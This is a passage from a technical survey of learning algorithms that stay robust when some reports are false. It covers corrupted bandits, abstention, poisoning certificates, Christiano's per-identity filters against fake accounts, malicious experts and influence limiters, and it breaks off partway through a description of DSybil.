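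Verified data can also help when the honest workers make mistakes. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) studies how to learn threshold rules, such as "unsafe if the score is above 7", from a crowd in which most workers are adversarial and the rest sometimes make mistakes. The rules can still be learned accurately, whatever the distribution of the items. Konstantinov and Lampert had earlier used a trusted dataset to decide how much weight to give each of many sources. Christiano's guarantee holds for every subset, so there is no need to choose between the halves.

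### Streams with a limited amount of corruption

Many streams have no usable labels. An advertising system, for example, may see only that someone viewed an advert and didn't click. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) consider a bot that repeatedly triggers a competitor's advert and never clicks, so that the advert looks unpopular. They limit the total size of the attacker's changes, as in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, to a *corruption budget* C. The size for each round is the largest change to any option's reward.

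Standard bandit algorithms can fail even when C is tiny. One of them tries the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. When the gaps between options are large, this takes on the order of log T rounds. An attacker who falsifies only those early results can get the best option dropped.

If the learner knows C, it can easily correct for the corruption. After n results for an option, the attacker can have shifted its average by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to its margin of error before dropping anything. If C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm and use some less often than others. A copy used in one round out of 64 receives only about 1/64 of the corruption, so a total corruption of 64 affects it about as much as a total of 1 would if it were used in every round. When a less-used copy shows that an option is bad, the learner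 can also drop that option from the copies it uses more often.

The regret of this method includes the product of C, the number of options M, and the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options, where Δ is an option's gap to the best. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) replaced this product with a sum, of order MC + Σ 1/Δ. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and C = 1,000, the product is 900,000 and the sum is about 10,000, ignoring logarithms. The paper's algorithm tries apparently bad options less often but never drops one permanently. It works in periods of increasing length and bases each period's choices only on results from the previous period, so the effect of an early lie fades.

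No algorithm can avoid losing reward of order C, even if it knows C. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the attacker tosses a coin and swaps the two reported rewards if it lands heads. The learner sees nothing that favours either option, so it chooses the wrong one about half the time. This is the earlier symmetry argument applied to a stretch of time. Even if the attacker falsifies only a small share of all reports, it can concentrate them so that about half the reports in that stretch are false.

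As Gupta and colleagues point out, when corruption means fake reviews or fraudulent clicks, only the uncorrupted rounds should count towards regret, and the additional regret of order C remains under this measure. Some bandit algorithms guarantee regret of order √T over all rounds together, whatever the attacker does. In the coin-toss example, they incur high regret on the uncorrupted rounds and offset it on the corrupted ones, which does not help honest users.

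Labels showing who sent each report would change this. Suppose 10 of 100 accounts are hostile, each account makes 10,000 decisions, and the attacker uses all 100,000 of its false reports in the first 200,000 rounds. A learner without labels makes the wrong choice in about 50,000 of the honest rounds, or about 556 per honest account. If reports covered both options and carried labels, an honest account could learn from its own reports alone, with a regret of at most 167.

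A stronger attacker sees which option the learner has chosen before altering the result. To estimate how good a rarely tried option is, many algorithms scale up its results. If the learner tries an option once in 100 rounds, each result counts 100 times, so an attacker who tampers only with those rounds gets 100 times the effect. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) removes this amplification for problems where d numbers describe each option. Its algorithm has regret of order √(dT log M) + dC, which is the best possible up to logarithms, but the learner has to know C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that if an algorithm performs well on clean data and does not know C, an attacker who sees its choices can force regret proportional to T with a budget of about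 √T. In a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 false results, or 0.1 per cent.

### Declining to answer

Another option is to let the learner abstain. Suppose a filter has to learn the score above which messages are unsafe. The cut-off must lie between the highest safe score and the lowest unsafe score it has seen, and after some time few ordinary messages fall in that gap. But an attacker can keep sending messages that do. The filter has to guess each time, even if it is always given the correct label afterwards. If it can pass such messages to a human moderator, the attack achieves little.

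Goel and colleagues introduced a general version of this problem in 2023. Ordinary items come from a fixed source, and an attacker may inject any number of others. The learner is penalized for each mistake and for each ordinary item on which it abstains, but not for abstaining on injected items. If the learner knows the source of the ordinary items, it can keep both kinds of error low. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, drop that assumption for attackers who plan their injections in advance and, for some families of rules, for attackers who adapt. When the two errors are balanced, each is of order T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 32,000 in a million rounds. They also prove that for some simple families any learner must let one of the errors reach order √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds.

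In that work, even injected items have correct labels. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows false labels and adaptive attackers. Its algorithm uses *brackets*, which are pairs of rules, one strict and one lenient, that agree on every item seen before the current block of rounds. It treats each bracket as an expert that predicts when its two rules agree and abstains when they don't, and it chooses among these experts using multiplicative weights. Injected items do little to increase wrongful abstentions, because a bracket whose rules agree on all past items also agrees on the ordinary ones among them, so its rules will probably agree on most future ordinary items. For families of rules that have suitable brackets, both errors are of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 in a million rounds. If all labels are correct, both fall to order √T, which matches the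 lower bound up to logarithms and factors that depend on the family.

With false labels, however, Montasser counts only the mistakes beyond those of the best single rule over all rounds, including the injected ones. Suppose 900,000 items are ordinary and 100,000 are injected with false labels. One rule is wrong only about the injected items, so it makes 100,000 mistakes. Another agrees with all the false labels but is wrong about 5 per cent of ordinary items, so it makes 45,000. The second rule is therefore the benchmark, and a learner that copies it meets the guarantee despite making 45,000 mistakes on ordinary items. Pooled regret had the same problem in the marketplace. If the learner knew which account sent each item, it could aim for few excess mistakes on every group of accounts, including the honest group.

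Even correctly labelled injections can harm a learner that trains on a fixed dataset. In Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, an attacker reads n clean examples and adds others with true labels. If the attacker adds another n examples, one algorithm that is optimal on clean data can have an error of 1/4, however large n is. Choosing any rule that fits all the data keeps the error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible on clean data, even under this attack. True labels never contradict the true rule, so it always remains a candidate.

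### Certificates for a particular learner

The guarantees so far describe how error grows with β, k, C or T, whereas a *certificate* is a computed limit on the damage an attack can do to one particular learner. Most earlier certificates covered attackers who alter a fixed dataset before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) computes certificates for attackers who watch an online learner and adapt, as someone might while a company trains a language model on user feedback.

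ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes the method. The learner updates an estimate after each data point. The attacker sees the current estimate and, with a fixed probability, replaces the next point. If the learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new value, a single false value of 1,000 shifts an estimate near zero by about 100. The certificate is an upper bound on the loss that the best such attack could cause. The designer then tunes the learner to keep down both this bound and its loss when there is no attacker.

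Bose and colleagues tested the approach on estimating averages. They tuned a defence on 10 normal distributions chosen at random from a set of 50, then tested it on poisoned data. The defended learner had a lower error than an undefended one across a range of learning rates and poisoning levels. Estimating an average is much simpler than training on human feedback, though ServiceNow suggests that the framework could also protect the reward models used in that training.

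The assumption of a fixed probability matters because it prevents the attacker from saving up false reports and releasing them together, as in the coin-toss attack on bandits. A certificate also can't remove the limit on unlabelled data. If each report is a 0 or a 1 and a tenth of all reports are false, then for any learner some attack causes an error of at least about 0.056, and a valid certificate has to allow for that error. To get a lower error, the learner would need to know which reports came from the same account, and each account would need to send more than one report.

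## Can honest users do almost as well as if they had known each other?

Every report in the marketplace carries the name of an account, and most accounts report many times. Suppose there are a million experts and 1,000 accounts, 900 of them honest. If the honest accounts knew each other, they could pool their reports, and each would have 30 times less regret than if it learned alone. Christiano's 2016 paper gives an algorithm that achieves much of this reduction without knowing which accounts are honest. The algorithm handles the basic version of the problem, in which each report gives the loss of every expert.

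### One copy of each expert for every possible honest set

The most direct solution uses *specialists*, which are experts that may make no recommendation in some rounds. For every expert x and every set S of identities, the learner creates a specialist that repeats x's recommendation when a member of S is active and makes none otherwise. One of these specialists pairs the best expert for the honest users with the honest set H. A learner that does nearly as well as this specialist in the rounds when a member of H is active has low regret on H.

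The learner starts by giving all specialists equal weights that add up to 1. In each round, it picks one of the advising specialists with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies each advising specialist's weight by 1 − η × (the specialist's loss − the learner's expected loss) and leaves the silent specialists' weights unchanged. Specialists that did better than the learner's expected loss gain as much weight in total as the others lose, so the weights still add up to 1.

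The guarantee follows from this. There are M experts and 2^N sets of identities, so the specialist for x and H starts with a weight of 1/(M·2^N). Its weight changes only in the T_H rounds that serve H, and can never exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives, for η up to ½,

regret on H ≤ ηT_H + (ln M + N ln 2)/η

With the best choice of η, the right-hand side is 2√(T_H(ln M + N ln 2)). If the 900 honest identities make 1,000 decisions each, it comes to 56 per identity, compared with 235 for an identity that learns alone. Most of the 56 comes from not knowing H, since N ln 2 is 693 and ln M is 14.

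The trouble is that the learner would have to store about 10³⁰⁷ weights.

Blum and Mansour, in *From External to Internal Regret*, solve a more general problem and run into the same obstacle. Their learner receives a list of *time selection functions*, each of which gives every round a weight between 0 and 1, and must have low regret under all of these weightings at once. It keeps a separate weight for each expert-function pair. This weight grows exponentially with the learner's regret for that pair, except that the learner's own loss is slightly discounted. The discount ensures that the sum of these weights never rises, so no single regret can become large. The resulting bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A list with one function for every possible honest set would therefore protect H, but it would have 2^N entries. Khot and Ponnuswami, in *Minimizing Wide Range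 Regret with Time Selection Functions*, later improved the bound for a broader version of the problem, in which the learner also competes with rules for modifying its own choices, but protecting H this way would still require a list of 2^N functions.

### Learning whom each expert should advise

Christiano's algorithm reverses the problem by keeping one copy of each expert and learning which identities that expert should advise. Each pair of an expert and an identity has a *filter*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the expert advises that identity. The example needs a billion filters, which a computer can store.

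Each expert x also has an *outer weight* a(x), which all identities share. Outer weights start at 1/M and filters at ½. A round then goes as follows:

1. The learner sees which identity u is active.
2. It multiplies each expert's outer weight by that expert's filter for u, written z(x).
3. It divides these products by their sum, so that they become probabilities p(x), and picks an expert at random according to them.
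4. It receives the reported loss ℓ(x) of every expert, and works out its own expected loss, ℓ(p) = Σ p(x)ℓ(x).
5. It updates the filters for u. Each filter is a small multiplicative-weights learner with two options, "advise" and "stay silent". Advising incurs the loss ℓ(x), and staying silent incurs ℓ(p). The filter is the current weight of "advise".
6. It updates the outer weights by multiplicative weights, charging each expert z(x)ℓ(x) + (1 − z(x))ℓ(p). An expert therefore pays its own loss to the extent that it advised, and the learner's loss for the rest.

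The filters learn at a rate of √(N/T), and the outer weights at a rate of √(log M / T). If the learner doesn't know T, it can guess a value, then double the guess and restart each time it reaches that many rounds.

The earlier example with merchants A and B shows what the filters do. Suppose the experts "always A" and "always B" have equal outer weights, and the filters have already learned something about each kind of user.

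| Active identity | Expert | Filter | Probability | Reported loss | Charge to outer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always A | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.4025 |
| Honest | Always B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.4475 |
| Manipulator | Always A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Manipulator | Always B | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the learner pooled the data, the manipulator's report would count fully and A would fall behind B by 1. Here A falls behind by only 0.18, because its filter for this identity is nearly closed. If all 90 honest identities and all 10 manipulators had these filters, then over one cycle B would fall behind by 4.05 on the honest reports and A by 1.8 on the false ones, so A would gain on B overall. With pooling, those figures were 9 and 10, and B came out ahead.

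If the manipulator keeps telling the same lie, A's filter for it closes further and B's opens further. The learner then almost always recommends B to the manipulator, both experts' charges approach zero, and the lie stops affecting anyone else.

### The proof

The proof combines one fact about the filters with one about the outer weights. Let rₜ(x) = ℓₜ(x) − ℓₜ(pₜ) be the *excess loss* of expert x in round t, which is negative when x does better than the learner. Let Σ_H denote the sum over the rounds that serve H. The learner's regret on H relative to x is then −Σ_H rₜ(x).

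The filters guarantee that an expert's excess loss in the rounds where it advises is not much more than if it had advised exactly the members of H:

Σₜ zₜ(x)rₜ(x) ≤ Σ_H rₜ(x) + O(√(TN))

To see why, take one identity u that is active in T_u rounds. Advising adds a loss of rₜ(x) relative to silence, so the filter adds an expected loss of zₜ(x)rₜ(x). A two-option learner with speed ε does at most about 1/ε + εT_u worse than either fixed option. This bounds its loss relative to "always advise" if u is in H, and relative to "never advise" if u is not. Summing over all N identities gives N/ε + εT, which is 2√(TN) when ε = √(N/T).

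The outer weights guarantee that no expert can beat the learner by much in the rounds where it advises:

−Σₜ zₜ(x)rₜ(x) ≤ O(√(T log M))

The argument works because the experts' average charge, weighted by outer weight, equals the learner's loss ℓ(p). Let W be the sum of a(x)z(x) over all experts. Advising contributes Wℓ(p) to the average, and silence contributes the remaining (1 − W)ℓ(p). In the table, for example, the charges for the honest user average 0.425, which is also the learner's expected loss. The ordinary guarantee for multiplicative weights then shows that the learner's total loss exceeds any expert's total charge by at most O(√(T log M)). Since expert x's charge in each round is ℓₜ(pₜ) + zₜ(x)rₜ(x), subtracting the learner's loss from both sides gives the inequality.

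Putting the two together,

regret on H = −Σ_H rₜ(x) ≤ −Σₜ zₜ(x)rₜ(x) + O(√(TN)) ≤ O(√(T(log M + N)))

The algorithm never uses H, so the bound holds for every set of identities and every expert at once. The proof assumes nothing about the reports from identities outside H. It compares their filters with always staying silent, which incurs no loss whatever those identities report.

For a small honest set, however, this bound is useless. If each identity makes 1,000 decisions, the bound comes to 35 per member for 900 honest identities, but 318 per member for 100. Learning alone gives 118. (These figures, and those that follow, leave out constant factors unless the text says otherwise.)

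### Two refinements

One weakness is that an expert can lose weight even when its advice does no harm on average. Suppose the best expert for H has the same average loss as the learner on identities outside H, but its loss is half a unit higher than the learner's in some rounds and half a unit lower in others. Its filters for these identities stay open because its average excess loss is zero. With η = 0.2, a bad round multiplies its outer weight by 0.9 and a good round by 1.1, so one of each multiplies it by 0.99. After 200 such rounds, the expert has 37 per cent of its weight left, and the learner is slower to find it when an honest user needs it.

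Christiano therefore adds a penalty to the cost of advising, equal to the learning speed times the square of the excess loss. The filters then close unless the expert's advantage makes up for the volatility. This reduces the √(T log M) part of the bound to √(T_H log M). The right learning speed now depends on T_H, which is unknown, so the algorithm runs several copies of each expert at different speeds (20 copies for a million rounds).

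The other weakness is that every filter starts at ½, which amounts to assuming that half of the identities are honest and makes the penalty larger than necessary when the true share is different. A filter that starts at θ adds a penalty of ln(1/θ) if it should open and ln(1/(1 − θ)) if it should close. For 900 honest identities out of 1,000, the total penalty is 693 when θ = 0.5 and 325 when θ = 0.9. For 990 honest identities, setting θ = 0.99 reduces it to 56. Since the honest share is unknown, the learner tries a range of starting values and uses multiplicative weights again to favour the ones that work best.

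Together, the refinements give a regret on H of order

√(αT(log M + N·h(α))), where h(α) = α log(1/α) + β log(1/β)

This assumes that honest identities account for a share α of the rounds. The function h is the *binary entropy*, and N·h(α) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose αN identities out of N. Dividing by the number of honest identities gives the regret of each one, which simplifies to

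- √(k(log M/|H| + β log(1/β))) for an honest majority
- √(k(log M/|H| + log(1/α))) for an honest minority

If the members of H knew each other, only the log M/|H| term would remain. The other term comes from their having to find each other, and it vanishes as β goes to zero.

### How much the honest users gain

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 identities and a million experts.

| Decisions per identity | Learning alone | 90% honest, H unknown | 90% honest, H known | 10% honest, H unknown | 10% honest, H known |
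|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 118 | 16 | 3.9 | 49 | 12 |

When 90 per cent of the identities are honest, honest users have about 7.5 times less regret than if they learned alone, and when 10 per cent are, they have 2.4 times less. Their regret is still about four times higher than if they had known each other, so they do almost as well only when the difference is averaged over many decisions. After 1,000 decisions, the difference is about 0.012 per decision with 90 per cent honest and 0.038 with 10 per cent honest.

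The simplified formulas make the algorithm look slightly better than it is. With h(α) written out in full, the ratios are 6.1 and 2.0. Trying out different learning speeds and starting values also adds a term of order √(T log log T) to the total regret on H. Over a million rounds, this term is about 1,600, or 2 per member in a group of 900 and 16 per member in a group of 100. In a group of ten it would be 160 per member, more than the regret of learning alone, so this version doesn't help very small groups.

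Christiano's dissertation removes the logarithm from the extra regret when most identities are honest by using filters that start fully open. Each filter is 1 minus η/2 times the expert's accumulated excess loss with that identity, clipped to between 0 and 1. An honest identity's filter for the best expert is then right from the start, so only the hostile identities add regret. The total regret on H is of order √(T(βN + log M)), which gives the extra regret of about √(kβ) per identity mentioned earlier. With 90 per cent honest, regret is 9.9 times lower than for learning alone. But with 10 per cent honest, this bound is worse than learning alone, because most of the open filters have to close.

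### Why a hostile majority is tolerable

In this setting, 100 honest users do better together than alone, even though an attacker controls the other 900 identities. A learner that has to estimate one average can't do so reliably when an attacker controls the majority.

Suppose the attacker divides its identities into nine groups of 100, and each group consistently praises a different merchant. The data now contain ten equally plausible groups, as in the problem for which Charikar and colleagues return a short list. But the learner doesn't have to choose one of the ten for everybody. When an honest user follows a hostile group's recommendation and gets a bad deal, that user's report starts to close the filter that let the recommendation through. Only that user's reports can change the filter, so the attacker can't reopen it.

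Each honest user therefore has to choose among about ten candidates, with a penalty of √(k log 10), whereas a user learning alone would choose among a million. The honest user's own experience serves the same purpose as the hand-checked reports in semi-verified learning.

No algorithm can do much better for a minority. Suppose everybody is honest, but the users form 1/α equal groups with unrelated tastes. Even if the algorithm were given every other user's group, it would still have to determine which group a new user belongs to. Christiano points out that this alone causes regret of order √(k log(1/α)).

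In the extreme case, a single honest user faces 999 hostile identities. If the filters start at 1/1,000, the true share of honest identities, the user's regret is of order √(k(log M + log N + 1)), about 25 per cent more than for learning alone. Joining an almost entirely hostile system therefore adds little to a user's regret, provided that the filters start at such a low value.

This protection requires that honest users see how their own decisions turn out and that the learner can make different decisions for different users. If one decision has to serve everyone, the attacker still affects honest users no matter what the learner finds out about the attacker, and regret can grow in proportion to T.

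### A few identities that report a great deal

The simplified algorithm's bound grows with T, the total number of rounds, so an attacker can weaken the guarantee by reporting more often. Suppose 900 honest identities make 1,000 decisions each. If 100 hostile identities are equally active, the bound is 35 per honest identity. If they are 100 times as active, it rises to 117, which is no better than learning alone.

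A different version in Christiano's dissertation prevents this by charging experts a small fee, f, for each round in which they advise. It also uses sharper guarantees for multiplicative weights, whose error terms count only the rounds in which the expert advises. With losses between 0 and 1, and with R for the cost of the filters' starting values (325 in this example), the two inequalities become

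Σₜ zₜ(rₜ + f) ≤ Σ_H (rₜ + f) + η Σₜ zₜ + R/η

−Σₜ zₜrₜ ≤ η Σₜ zₜ + (ln M)/η

The sum of zₜ runs over all rounds, so it is the only place where the number of hostile reports could matter. If the fee is 2η, adding the inequalities makes this sum cancel:

regret on H = −Σ_H rₜ ≤ 2ηT_H + (R + ln M)/η

Only the honest rounds remain. In the example, the bound is 19 per honest identity. Hostile identities still affect R, so the bound depends on how many of them there are but not on how often they report. Robust averaging doesn't have this property unless the system first limits how much each account can contribute.

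The designer must choose η and the starting value of the filters, and the best choices depend on how many identities are honest and how active they are. A rough guess for η is good enough, since misjudging T_H by a factor of two raises the best possible bound by only 6 per cent. The full algorithm in the 2016 paper sets both automatically, but its bound includes a term for how much the experts' excess losses vary outside H, and an attacker can increase that term by reporting more.

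### Users as tasks

Earlier work studied learners that serve many users, but without an attacker. *Multitask Learning with Expert Advice*, by Abernethy, Bartlett and Rakhlin, considers a learner that faces several related prediction tasks and knows which task each round belongs to. Their example is an investor who treats each day's trading as a separate task and expects a few strategies to do well on most days. The benchmark lets each task use the best of m experts. The learner chooses m, but the best set of m experts is known only in hindsight. If the tasks are N identities and there are M experts in total, the learner's extra loss relative to this benchmark is of order N log m + m log(M/m), because each identity has to choose among m experts and the group has to find those m among the M.

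This benchmark includes every identity, so an attacker can distort it. Suppose m = 2, and each of the 90 honest users loses 0.40 with merchant A and 0.50 with B or C. Ten hostile identities report a loss of 0 for B and 1 for the others, and another ten do the same for C. The total reported loss per cycle is then 45 for B and C but 46 for either pair that includes A, so a learner can match the benchmark without ever recommending A.

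Christiano proves a similar bound for every set H separately. Compared with the best division of H into m groups, each with its own expert, the regret is of order √(T(m log M + N log m)). Because the bound holds for each H separately, hostile identities can't use up the m groups. If all 1,000 identities are honest but have five different tastes, each one's regret is about 2.9 times lower than if it learned alone. The bound also partly addresses a limitation of the original benchmark, which gives all honest users the same expert.

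The multitask learner's predictions are also hard to compute. Abernethy and colleagues prove that finding them exactly is as hard as calculating the permanent of a matrix, a sum over all permutations that no known algorithm computes quickly. They give an efficient method for tasks that arrive one after another, and approximate the answer by random sampling when tasks alternate. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen, 2012) later used specialists to get an efficient algorithm with a better bound.

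Christiano's dissertation notes that their technique can also simulate the 10³⁰⁷ specialists from the start of this section. Let F(x,u) be the product of all the factors by which the rounds of identity u have multiplied the weight of a specialist for x. Then the specialist for x and the set S has a weight proportional to the product of F(x,u) over the members of S. Adding up over all 2^N sets gives Π(1 + F(x,v)), a product of only N terms. When u is active, the specialists for x that advise have a total weight of

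F(x,u)/(1 + F(x,u)) × Π(1 + F(x,v))

The first factor depends on u and lies between 0 and 1, like a filter, and the second is the same for all identities, like an outer weight. The learner therefore needs to store only one number for each pair of an expert and an identity, as in the reversed algorithm. If η and the filters' starting value are chosen to suit H, the regret of this version has the same constant factor of 2 as learning alone, so the ratios of 6.1 and 2.0 hold exactly for the proved bounds.

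The shortcut works only if the learner treats identities independently, because otherwise the sum doesn't factor. With separate filters, the designer can switch to a different filtering method, such as one that uses information about which users are friends.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The algorithm offers little protection to people who use the system only a few times. With β = 0.1, the extra regret of √(kβ) is 0.32 for someone who makes a single purchase, when the worst possible loss is 1. Pooling all the reports could be safer. If everyone is equally active, manipulators can add at most about β per decision to each honest user's loss under pooling, compared with √(β/k) under the algorithm. The algorithm's figure is lower only when k exceeds 1/β, which means about 10 decisions each if 10 per cent of identities are hostile, and about 100 if 1 per cent are.

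Some extra loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one merchant always causes a loss of 0.5, and the other causes a loss of 0 or 1 at the toss of a fair coin. Every learner then has an expected loss of 0.5 per round. After k rounds each, about half of the identities will have been lucky, in that the second merchant caused them less loss than the first, by an average of 0.4√k. Relative to the best merchant for each half, the two halves together have a regret of 0.4√k for every lucky member, so one of them must have a regret of at least 0.2√k per member. Either half could be the honest set, with an attacker tossing the coins for the other, and having more identities doesn't reduce the regret per member. Christiano uses coin tosses in a similar way to prove a lower bound of order √(NT) for a related problem, in which users decide whether to deal with each merchant they meet.

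If the same people used several services, the learner would need to find out who was honest only once, rather than once per service. Christiano shows that this is possible in principle, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of services. Storage is another obstacle, since a system with a hundred million users and a million experts would need 10¹⁴ filters. He leaves open whether an algorithm could work by storing only one number per user and one per expert.

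Full feedback is a stronger requirement. The filters compare each expert's loss with the learner's, so every report has to include the losses of all the experts, not just the chosen one. If users report only on the merchant they chose and there are many merchants, they can lose most of the benefit of working together.

Finally, the attacker can add more identities. For the same 900 honest users with 1,000 decisions each, the regret bound per honest user is 16 with 100 hostile identities, 48 with 8,100 and 68 with 89,100. It reaches the bound for learning alone only at about a million hostile identities per honest one. The bound grows slowly, but accounts are often free. Christiano suggests that a system could charge an entry fee for each identity and redistribute the money, so that new hostile identities would pay for the damage they do.

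## What limits the damage done by fake identities?

Many systems give an account more influence as it builds up a record of accurate reports. An attacker can exploit this by reporting truthfully until an account is trusted and then submitting false reports. An attacker who can open accounts freely can also abandon a discredited one and start again.

### A liar that rebuilds its reputation

Etesami and colleagues study a system with one honest expert and one malicious expert that knows the truth. The honest expert is right with probability μ, so following it alone would give an average loss of 1 − μ per round. The malicious expert adds almost nothing to this loss if it always lies, but it can do lasting harm if it uses the experts' current weights to choose its predictions.

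*Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple policy of this kind. Suppose that μ is 0.8, each error halves an expert's weight, and the two experts start with equal weights.

1. While the malicious expert holds half of the total weight, it lies. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share falls to a third.
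2. While its share is a third, it tells the truth. As soon as the honest expert makes a mistake, the malicious expert's share returns to a half, and it lies again.

In the long run, the malicious expert lies in a fifth of the rounds. The expected loss is 0.6 in those rounds and 0.133 in the others, for an average of 0.227. Over 10,000 rounds, the attack adds about 267 to the loss, whereas constant lying adds less than 1.3.

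The extra loss per round is μ(1 − μ) times the difference between the two shares, so harsher penalties make the attack more harmful. If each error cut an expert's weight to a hundredth of its value, the malicious expert's share would swing between 0.50 and 0.01, almost tripling the harm. The attacker would lose nearly all its influence after a lie, but a single mistake by the honest expert would restore it. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no policy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 in this example.

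Etesami and colleagues compute the best policy by working backwards from the last round. This is feasible because an expert's share depends only on the difference between the number of penalized lies and the number of mistakes the honest expert made alone, so few different shares are possible. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of rounds. In their simulations, the gap between the best adaptive policy and constant lying widened with the number of rounds. But if the attacker knows nothing about the outcomes, which may follow any pattern, its best strategy is to guess at random.

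Making the penalties milder over time counters the attack. Bayraktar and colleagues show that if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number, the average loss returns to 1 − μ in the long run. Over 10,000 rounds, the adversary can then add at most about 118 to the expected loss, whatever its policy. With a fixed rate η, the guarantee for multiplicative weights allows an extra loss of η times the best expert's loss. The attack exploits this extra term, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

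The remedy assumes a fixed set of experts. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that if every new identity starts with some trust, an attacker who keeps opening accounts can cause unlimited harm. A trial period doesn't solve this, because a fake identity can cast ten correct votes to pass the trial and then cheat.

### Limiting each rater's influence

Resnick and Sami's *influence limiter*, introduced in 2007 and summarised in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), bounds the total harm from a given number of fake identities. The system predicts whether one target user, or a group who all receive the same recommendations, will like an item. Other people's ratings arrive one at a time, and each can move the prediction. If the target user later rates the item, that rating shows how good the prediction was.

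The designer chooses n, the number of fake identities to guard against, and c, the total harm they may do. The system then works as follows:

1. Every rater starts with a reputation of c/n.
2. When a rater rates an item, the system works out how far the rating would move the prediction. It shrinks this move until the most harm it could do is no greater than the rater's reputation.
3. When the target user rates the item, the system measures how much each rater's move reduced or increased the error. It adds any reduction to that rater's reputation and subtracts any increase.

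Step 2 prevents a reputation from falling below zero, so a rater who starts with c/n can never do more than c/n of harm beyond the good it has done. Together, n fakes can therefore do at most c of net harm, however few of the raters are honest.

A simple way to apply the cap is to move the prediction only part of the way to where the rating alone would put it. A rater with a reputation of 0.2, for example, moves it a fifth of the way. If the system measures squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, this move can't increase the error by more than 0.2.

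Suppose that c = 1 and n = 100, so newcomers start with a reputation of 0.01. The system initially predicts a 0.50 chance that the target user will like an item, and the user will in fact like it. An honest rater with a good record would raise the prediction to 0.90. Two fake identities then try to push it to 0. One is new, and the other has earned a reputation of 0.20 with accurate ratings.

| Rater | Reputation before | Prediction after the rating | Squared error | Reputation after |
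|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Honest, experienced | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.660 |
| Fake, new | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| Fake, experienced | 0.20 | 0.554 | 0.199 | 0.096 |

Without limits, the fakes would have pushed the prediction to 0 and the error to 1. With the limits, the new fake has almost no effect. The experienced fake does 0.104 of harm, but it had already reduced the target user's errors by 0.19, so the user is still better off than if that fake had never taken part. Two fakes can't escape the limits by having one spoil a prediction and the other repair it, because the second gains only as much reputation as the first loses.

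Resnick and Sami point out that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly. But their guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. In a prediction market, a trader can make a losing trade to mislead later traders and then profit from their mistakes. A recommender is more exposed to such attacks than a prediction market because it usually uses a well-known algorithm to combine ratings, so an attacker can work out how a false rating will affect later predictions.

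*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) allows for such attacks. Its learner simulates a market in which each identity has a budget, and it rewards identities only for improving the current forecast, so copying an earlier report earns nothing. The benchmark is a learner that knows the honest set H and ignores everyone else. Regret relative to this benchmark is bounded if the learner observes the true parameters after each item, such as the exact share of customers a merchant satisfies. If it observes only a single customer's outcome, the regret bound does not apply, but Kutty and Sami can still limit the damage and the amount of honest information the learner discards.

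### What protection costs honest newcomers

The influence limiter treats honest newcomers the same as fakes, so it largely ignores their first ratings. Suppose that each of an honest rater's ratings would reduce the error by 0.1 if it counted in full. With the proportional cap, the rater's reputation then grows by at least 10 per cent per item. It takes at most about 48 items to rise from 0.01 to 1, when the rater's influence is no longer limited. If the system guards against a million fakes instead of 100, this takes about 145 items. The number of items only triples for 10,000 times as many fakes because reputations grow exponentially.

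Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of log(n/c) information from each honest rater, totaled across all the items they rate. They also prove that any system with the same protection must discard this much in the worst case. The proof uses fakes that guess at random. If items are equally likely to be good or bad, about one in 1,000 fakes will guess right ten times in a row, so a system facing 1,000 fakes can't safely give full influence to everyone with ten correct ratings. With a million fakes, even twenty correct ratings would not be enough.

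No useful recommender can therefore give this guarantee against an unlimited number of fakes, because doing so would require ignoring honest raters completely.

A user's own history can provide protection too. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) studies recommenders that predict a user's ratings from other people's. For all linear algorithms of this type, the distortion that manipulators cause is at most

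(1/m) × ln(1/(1 − r))

where m is the number of products the user has already rated and r is the manipulators' share of the data. For a user with 20 ratings, the bound is 0.035 if half of the data is false and 0.115 if 90 per cent is. It holds even if the manipulators coordinate. As the user rates more products, it becomes clearer whether honest or manipulated data better represents that user's tastes, and the false data loses weight.

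### DSybil and the test for "enough help"

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for services such as Digg, a site where users vote for news stories. It assumes that each story is either good or bad for a given user, and uses only votes in favour. Fake votes can easily outnumber honest ones on such sites because perhaps only one user in 100 or 1,000 votes on any given item.

DSybil keeps separate trust scores for each user it advises. With suitable units, the rules are:

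1. Every voter starts with no trust.
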